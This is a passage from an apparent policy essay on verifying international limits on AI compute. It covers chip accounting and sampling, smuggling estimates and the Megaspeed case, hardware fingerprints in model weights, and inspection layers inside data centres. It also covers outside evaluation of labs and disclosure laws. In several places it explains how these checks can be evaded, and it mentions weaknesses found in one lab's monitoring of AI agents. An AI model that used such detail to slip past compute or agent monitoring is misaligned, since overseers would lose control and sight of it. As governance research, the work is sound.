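The middle row is the most worrying. A hidden site with 50,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training compute in about ten months, and a search that found nothing would hardly change a skeptic's mind about whether such a site existed. The boundaries between the rows will also move up as chips become more efficient.

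A project spread over several sites is harder to place in the table. Ten hidden sites with 9,000 H100-equivalents each would have nearly as much capacity as one site at the top of the middle row. If monitors had a 5 percent chance of finding each site, independent of the others, they would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. But if the sites were so alike that monitors who missed one would miss them all for the same reason, the chance could be as low as 5 percent.

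## Counting the world's AI chips

Satellites may miss a hidden site with a few thousand AI chips, but very few factories can make those chips. This is the main reason Scher and Thiergart, like many other researchers, would rather track chips from manufacture onward than search for the buildings that later house them.

### Where the chips come from

AI chips depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories, ASML's lithography machines and a few memory makers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the logic, the part of a chip that does the calculations. Another factory packages the logic and memory together, and firms such as Supermicro and Dell build the finished chips into servers.

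A company could hardly build its own version of this supply chain secretly, because doing so takes many years and a great deal of money. China has been building one, but openly and with the resources of a large state.

Chips are harder to count once they leave the factory. Many pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies before anyone uses them, and at each step the record depends on what the seller or buyer chose to write down.

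### Balancing the account

Inspectors could draw up a material balance for chips, as they did for South Africa's uranium:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips retired

Inspectors would start by adding up production from the records of factories and designers. They would then subtract the chips they counted in data centers, warehouses and laboratories, and those that owners could prove had burned out or been scrapped. Any remaining gap would mean that chips were hidden or lost, or that there was a mistake in the accounting.

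Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026 can serve as a proxy for the number of chips made. If inspectors located 19 million of them and owners could prove that they had retired another 600,000, that would leave 400,000 unaccounted for. The figures for located and retired chips are illustrative, because nobody has carried out such a count.

An error of 1 percent in the production figure would be 200,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, that many chips could match Grok 4's training compute in about ten weeks. The other figures would have errors too. Suppose the count of located chips is also off by 1 percent, or 190,000, and the number of retired chips by 120,000. If the errors are independent, they combine to about

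√(200,000² + 190,000² + 120,000²) ≈ 300,000

The true gap could then easily be anywhere from 100,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the account seemed to balance perfectly, a covert project could have 300,000.

Chips are much easier to track than uranium in one respect. Inspectors have to weigh or sample uranium, and every measurement has some error. A chip is a separate object, and its maker can give it a serial number. With a full list of serial numbers, inspectors could look for particular chips instead of comparing totals, and could ask the last known buyer of each missing chip where it went.

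Inspectors would not need to read every chip's number, because random sampling works for chips as it does for containers of uranium. Suppose a data center reports 100,000 chips but has sent 1,000 of them to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one is missing (1 − 0.99^300). If the owner has moved only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26 percent. The method works only if the factory put every chip on the list and the owner can't copy a missing chip's number onto another chip.

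### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

The American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The United States restricted these sales in October 2022 and has tightened the rules since. Smugglers have had to get past sales records, customs declarations and occasional site visits, and an AI agreement would probably rely on the same checks at first.

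Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI compute. It combines estimates of the chips leaving lawful trade and the chips on sale inside China.

To estimate how many chips were smuggled, the researchers listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. The cases totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of them, one involving Supermicro servers and the other a cloud company called Megaspeed, made up almost 90 percent. The researchers reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

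The estimate depends heavily on what share of the smuggled compute was detected, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The total would be less than 190,000 if they were 80 percent of all the smuggled compute, 600,000 if they were 25 percent, and 1.5 million if they were 10 percent. Epoch AI considered detection rates across this range, with a central value of about 25 percent based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its full model gives a median of 530,000 by this method.

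To estimate the market inside China, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Their median estimate was 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the methods share some of their evidence and both contain large guesses. The world total is also uncertain. Epoch AI describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025. But its published totals were 15 million in January 2026 and 20 million in May. Different cut-off dates or conversion rates may explain the mismatch, but the difference between 15 and 22 million is about ten times the median smuggling estimate. An inspectorate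 could not use production figures this uncertain to check whether chips were missing.

### Why other estimates differ

An earlier report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers 2024 alone. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China that year, with a median estimate of around 140,000. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

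Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure, but this is not independent confirmation because Epoch AI based part of its method on the CNAS model. Most of the difference between the headline numbers comes from 2025, when smuggling grew and more of the chips were powerful new models.

C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for smuggled chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, for $1.7 million (C4ADS, 2026). It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have contained about 450 chips.

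That makes about 500 chips, or roughly a thousandth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved by the end of 2025. C4ADS, which was not trying to measure the total, notes that its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. Inspectors who relied on similar records could find real cases and still miss nearly all of the smuggling.

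Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, has since made a broader one in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Grunewald estimated that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI left out remote use, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China.

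| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled chips, from a model | 2024 | About 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled compute, from a model | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| C4ADS | Chips and shipments in public records | 2023 to January 2026 | 56 chips, plus 50 shipments worth $13.4 million |
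| Grunewald | Smuggled and remotely used compute | November 2026 | Almost half of China's AI compute |

Even legal remote use makes covert projects harder to find, because inspectors who knew where every chip was would still have to find out who was using each one.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 of these chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. US officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies.

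The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Singapore's police began their own in February 2025 to find out whether companies had made false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia, and whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police could not determine this from the companies' declarations and needed records from the countries where the servers came from and where they ended up. The ministry complained that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent and that the US authorities had given little help despite repeated requests.

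In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). Later that year, Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips at the US government's request. Grunewald recounts that Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

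Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it had found there. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

No authority has publicly established that Megaspeed sent chips to China. In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offense, although they believed she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that the investigation of Megaspeed would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

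The US Commerce Department had just put Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or could become involved in diverting chips, but does not say that any of them has. The Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of December 1.

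Even if Nvidia has now found every chip, the checks worked badly. Its first audit came about two years after the imports began and left 50,000 chips unaccounted for. By Epoch AI's conversion, those chips equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough to match Grok 4's training compute in a little over four months. Nvidia had also sold the chips it was counting, so its assurance that none are missing is weaker evidence than an independent inventory.

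In another case, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China (Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). According to the indictment, the company that ordered the servers lacked the capacity to store or use them all. Grunewald reports that the buyer was a firm in Bangkok, and that about $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

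Courts have yet to decide whether the allegations are true, but inspectors could use the same comparison elsewhere. If a buyer's chips need far more electricity than its data centers can supply, inspectors should ask where the rest of the chips are going. This check is useful because a company can forge a delivery note much more easily than it can fake a 100-megawatt building.

### Chip traces in finished models

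Missing chips may leave traces in the models they help to create. In November 2026 news outlets reported on *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study by the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs. It found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US license for export to China, in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. The analysis required only the models' published weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training.

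Before training, software fills a model's weights with numbers that look random but depend entirely on a starting value called a seed. The chip divides the positions among parallel threads in rotation. With four threads, the first fills positions 1, 5 and 9, but with five, it fills 1, 6 and 11. The same seed therefore gives a different arrangement on a chip that uses a different number of threads. For a large model, Nvidia's older Hopper chips use 270,336 threads, while Blackwell chips use 303,104 or 311,296, depending on the version.

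Training changes most of the weights but leaves faint traces of the original arrangement. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. They measured each match in sigma, which is how far a result stands out from random variation. With that many attempts, the best match from chance alone should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed the hardware.

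The only other possible explanation the researchers found was an AMD chip in an unusual configuration, but AMD and Nvidia chips give slightly different results for one calculation. The researchers used this difference to test DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Owen, 2026, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*). Of 377 values where the two brands would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, although the researchers think AMD is very unlikely for those as well.

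This is strong evidence that someone created the models' starting weights on Blackwell chips. It supports, but does not prove, the suspicion that the companies also trained the models on these chips. It also cannot show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law, since a Chinese company could have rented them abroad.

Forensic tests would be much less useful against a covert project, whose owner would keep the weights secret. Even a developer who publishes a model can avoid this test by creating the starting weights on another kind of chip. In February 2026 a US official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). A match can give inspectors good reason to ask questions, but the lack of a match is weak evidence about what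 hardware a company has.

The study also suggests that a serious project may need few chips. It estimates, with low confidence, that each model's final training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two or three months. If each Blackwell performs like 2.5 H100s, 3,000 of them equal 7,500 H100-equivalents. That is far too few to match Grok 4 quickly, but enough to train one of China's leading models. It is also below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellites start to be useful. To notice 7,500 missing from a world total of 20 million, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.96 percent of the chips.

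### Following chips after the sale

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. Such a device can reveal a diversion while it is happening, but not after a smuggler finds it or takes the server apart. Dealers supplying DeepSeek allegedly dismantled servers, took them through customs under false pretenses and reassembled them in China, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

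Chips could help verify their own location. CNAS recommends software that would let owners prove that their chips are not in China. In one version, a trusted server sends a question to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds, or 5 each way, must have come from within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. This is too imprecise near a border, so inspectors would need servers in many places.

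An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting its key and answering from another computer. Chips that don't reply at all are a harder problem. Such a chip might be in a secret data center, but it might also be broken, in storage or on a classified network, so inspectors would have to follow up on every one in person.

Nvidia was reportedly developing a location feature for Blackwell and later chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, said mandatory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*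 (2026).

Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check for exported advanced chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement, and lets it choose among several methods, including location signals and on-site audits. Rehman's main objection is that the audits need only be "periodic". If owners can predict a visit, they can move the evidence beforehand, so inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice.

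In early December 2026, Congress was still considering the act for the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed including a group of measures on chip sales to China in the same bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the act passes, it will not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's known AI capacity is.

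An international agreement could go further and put inspectors in the factories. They would count the wafers, the silicon disks on which a factory makes chips, and estimate the share of chips that work. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, and half the chips work, so it makes 300,000 good chips. If it told inspectors that only 45 percent worked, it could hide 30,000. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the testing of chips and the destruction of faulty ones. They would also have to check who was buying the chips. CNAS notes that TSMC came under US investigation over its role in making chips for Huawei.

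The main gaps in all these measures are chips that are already in use and chips that China makes for itself.

| Measure | New chips from outside China | Chips already sold | Chips made in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment trackers | During the journey only | No | No |
| Location checks | Yes, while the chip is connected | Only if the chip can run the new software | Only if Chinese designers add them |
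| Factory inspections | Yes | No | Only if China admits inspectors |
| Worldwide inventory | Yes | Yes, if owners declare them or inspectors find them | Yes, under the same condition |

A covert project could run on old chips for several years before they wore out or became obsolete. Outsiders can estimate the number of Chinese chips from Huawei's sales and from the equipment its suppliers have bought. Those estimates are unlikely to be accurate to within 1 percent, so inspectors would need access to the factories to make a reliable count.

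### Does smuggling show that tracking fails?

Skeptics can point to chip smuggling. The United States had strong reasons to keep these chips out of China, and one American company designed most of them, yet smugglers probably still moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents there. Much of what investigators know about the smuggling comes from cases they uncovered after the chips were gone. If the world's most powerful government can't track chips from one dominant supplier, an international inspectorate may not do better.

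Supporters of an agreement reply that export controls are a poor test, because the United States has to enforce them against the wishes of the country receiving the chips. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise openly. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and its police investigate only possible breaches of Singapore's own law. The US agency responsible had $191 million in 2025 for all its work, only part of which concerns AI chips. Under a treaty, China would have to outlaw the trade, declare its chips and admit inspectors, and the other members would have to share their records.

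*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports this more hopeful view. It concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions, although some agreements would need major investment. But a treaty only helps if governments really cooperate. In a discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for checking known data centers, one participant objected that the scheme would fail if a government could build data centers without inspectors knowing. The person who replied conceded that trusted chip tracking was an important problem that had to be solved first, and that its solutions were probably more political than technical.

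The supporters' reply is convincing about ordinary smuggling, which would become much riskier if the Chinese police were also trying to stop it. It is less convincing about a covert project run by the Chinese government, or any other, because that government could sign the treaty, arrest the smugglers and keep some of their chips.

The first inventory would therefore matter a great deal. Chinese companies would have little reason to admit they had smuggled chips if they expected to lose them, so an agreement could offer an amnesty to owners who declared them by a fixed date. Inspectors could then treat any undeclared chip they found later as a violation. But they would not know how many smuggled chips to expect, because Epoch AI's estimate spans a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If owners declared 500,000, that could be nearly all of them or less than a third.

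## Checks inside declared data centers and known companies

Even a complete inventory of the world's AI chips would not show what anyone was using them for. To learn that, inspectors need the chips' owners to give them access to buildings, records or staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025 by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, sets out a design for such checks. The design covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so it excludes research on a small number of chips.

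### Six layers of checks

The design separates checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. Checking declared work means confirming that a model came from the data and code its owner reported and that it passes the tests the agreement requires. Undeclared work could run on chips that inspectors know about or on chips they don't.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle do both jobs.

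| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they do, for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker, and some older chips may need replacing | Not reliably |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Not reliably |
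| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the computing that the sensors imply with the declared total, and re-run some of the work | Inspectors need their own secure computers and new ways to analyze the data | Not reliably |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations privately | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people may lie without being caught | Yes |
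| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the results | Yes |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, though nobody knows how much. The technical layers could eventually leave much smaller margins of error, but Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems. The researchers found a plausible solution to each problem, but most of these solutions still need to be built and tested.

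They also describe the layers as largely independent. That seems right for a power meter and a whistleblower, which are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The claim is less convincing for whistleblowers and interviews, since a small, loyal team could defeat both.

### Fingerprints and re-runs

An owner will not let a rival's inspectors read customers' messages or copy its models. Inspectors can instead use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can recover the data from its hash.

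*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and hash all data passing in either direction. Inspectors would receive only the timestamped hashes, and the owner would store the data.

Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The owner can't substitute more innocent data, because its hash would not match. The data goes into a sealed computer, which runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. The inspectors learn whether the two outputs match, plus anything else the agreement entitles them to know. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a complete system along these lines, which captures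 everything and later audits random samples.

If the results agree, the sampled work was what the owner said it was. The device can't show that the chips did nothing else. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the cables, which helps only if those results can't leave another way. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the building, which equipment they touch, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for hidden data centers to others.

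### How many samples are enough

The arithmetic is the same as for containers of uranium. If a share *f* of the recorded jobs is illicit, all jobs are about the same size, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one illicit job is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1 percent of the work is illicit, 3,000 random checks will catch at least one instance with a probability of 95 percent (1 − 0.999^3,000). With 1,000 checks, the probability is 63 percent. If a fraction *f* of the work is illicit, inspectors need about 3/*f* checks to be 95 percent sure of catching some of it. This number is nearly the same whether the data center ran a million jobs or a trillion, so sampling can take little work even at an enormous site.

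Whether 0.1 percent is a low enough target depends on what it is a percentage of. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.1 percent of the computation is the work of 100 chips. Running for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 1/400 of what Grok 4's training took, but more than 100 times the level at which the MIRI Technical Governance Team would require a report. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed worldwide in May 2026, 0.1 percent is 20,000, enough to match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about two years. Inspectors should therefore make 3,000 checks at each large site, rather than 3,000 in the whole world.

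Inspectors should also repeat their checks. If only 0.01 percent of a site's work is illicit, 3,000 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding any of it. If inspectors run 3,000 checks every month and the illicit work continues, the chance reaches 97 percent within a year.

The formula assumes that checking an illicit job always exposes it. If re-running exposes such jobs only half the time, the 95 percent falls to 78 percent. The formula also ignores false alarms. If one honest job in 1,000 fails to match because of a software bug or a faulty chip, 3,000 checks will produce about three false alarms, which is about as many illicit jobs as they would catch at a site where 0.1 percent of the work is illicit.

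Cheaters have less to fear if they can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every bug as a violation. The working draft proposes testing the system for typical errors beforehand and agreeing on a procedure in which the owner discloses more and more until both sides can tell whether a mismatch was caused by error or malice.

Sampling tests whether the records are correct. To test whether they are complete, inspectors can add up all the declared computing and compare it with the total estimated from power meter readings. This comparison can rule out a large hidden job at a known site, but not a small one. If it were accurate to 2 percent (an illustrative figure), the work of 2,000 chips could go undetected at a site with 100,000 H100s. In a year, those chips could do about a twentieth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

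### What the checks cost

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months with fairly cheap parts. A full system would cost far more. The working draft's targets are a cost below 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 percent, and installation in weeks or months.

Storage seems manageable for a large data center. When a chatbot sends its answer piece by piece, the packaging around each piece (usually a word or part of one) takes about 200 bytes. A site producing a million pieces a second would have to store about 17 terabytes of packaging a day.

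Re-running the same work can give a slightly different result, because chips round off numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. Developers can keep the order the same, but this slows the work. The AI company Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5 percent, and DeepSeek reports a minimal one.

Inspectors might not need to re-run anything if the owner could prove mathematically that the declared model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype for producing such proofs. A developer first commits to a particular model, and can then prove that it produced a given response without revealing the model's weights. The overhead is high, at 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

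That overhead rules out proving every answer, but inspectors could request proofs for a random sample. If a proof takes 95 times as much computing as the answer, 3,000 proofs take as much as 285,000 answers, which is very little for a service that handles millions of requests a day. The developer would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the inspectors wanted. Even then, the proofs would not show what else the chips had been doing, or whether the approved model was safe.

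Other parts of the system work less well so far. Some designs would have inspectors periodically wipe the chips' memory so that nothing undeclared could accumulate there. In an initial test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, provably wiping one rack of equipment took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Even a perfect re-run shows only that a certain program produced a certain result. Someone still has to decide whether the program was training a new model or using an existing one (inference). Computer scientists have proved that no method can classify every possible program correctly, so the practical proposals restrict what owners may run.

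Inspectors could keep a list of approved models and code, with a fingerprint of each, and pass a job only if it used something on the list. Training changes a model, so the new version would not match any of the fingerprints.

Another approach is to limit how fast racks of chips can exchange data. In ordinary training, racks constantly send one another corrections to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, a full set of corrections is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Text questions and answers would probably still get through easily. But the methods Rahman studied for training across distant sites need much less communication. Researchers have published little about how well these methods work across thousands of racks, so it is hard to say how much such a limit would slow training.

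Reuter and colleagues have proposed a related rule that inspectors could check without seeing the program. The rule would let each job take in and send out only a small amount of data and use only limited computing, enough to answer a question but far too little to train a large model.

The difference between training and use is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software or people score them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor answers like those that scored well. Producing the answers looks just like ordinary use, and only the adjustment changes the model. An agreement that restricts "training" would have to specify whether it covers producing answers for reinforcement learning.

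### Protecting trade secrets

The owner may fear that the sealed computer will leak secrets if the inspectors' government builds it, while the inspectors may doubt its results if the owner does. The working draft recommends repeating each calculation on several independently built machines that are cut off from any network, and releasing only the agreed result. Cankaya and colleagues would put a simple optical splitter on the cables to give the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive.

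Limits on how fast data can leak protect models much better than ideas. If a leak could carry only 1,000 bits a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter would take about 250 years, but a page describing a new training method could leak in about 16 seconds. Companies that consider their methods their main advantage may therefore resist re-runs even if their models are safe from theft. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing beyond the claim being proved would suit them better.

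### METR inside Anthropic

Known companies can also have secrets that matter for judging how close the world is to dangerous AI. The leading laboratories have unreleased models, and no agreement forbids this. Outsiders can study the released models but need the company's help to learn about the others.

The most thorough attempt so far is by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI. Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their work on research speed ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training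 compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent.

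The main public evidence is an index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. This could mean the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

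Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the scores of the unreleased models are included. If methods are also improving twice as fast, the tenfold safety margin calculated earlier would run out in half the time, and monitors relying on public information would not know it.

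Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full version might not be certain.

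Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was compatible with its central estimate, but only someone who had read both versions could see how close that estimate was to two.

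METR has also disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

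All this is good evidence about the pace of research at a cooperative company, but much weaker evidence that the company has no hidden project. METR was measuring speed rather than searching for undeclared training runs, and it spent only about half a person-year on the work. METR wrote that the methods it used in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. A rival government also couldn't see the evidence itself, so it would have to trust METR's judgment.

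Outside evaluators are also targets for spies. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

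The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company is entitled to limit who shares its secrets, and evaluators would lose their access if staff ignored those limits. But if employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. Evaluators can then infer less from hearing no complaints.

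Some formal contact between OpenAI and METR continued. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, found several new weaknesses. An inspectorate could avoid some of this uncertainty by having each company put in writing, before inspections begin, what its staff may tell inspectors without asking a manager.

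### What the law requires companies to disclose

Two laws require some disclosure even from companies that don't want evaluators on site. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies its strictest requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

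The summaries are confidential. Companies may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report such risks. However, a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it releases that model.

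The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, that threshold. The company must then assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documents that officials can demand.

These duties fall on companies that place models on the European market, and the Act excludes research and development before a release. The preamble exempts some purely internal uses but adds that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant rules. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the Act covers a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research.

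Both laws make it riskier for a company to conceal a very large model, because officials could punish a false statement or a missing notification. They help less with a worldwide search. California's threshold is 10,000 times the reporting limit proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, and the European threshold is 1,000 times that limit. The most useful information goes to officials in California or Brussels, not to Beijing. The European Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, which is where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

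### What governments might accept

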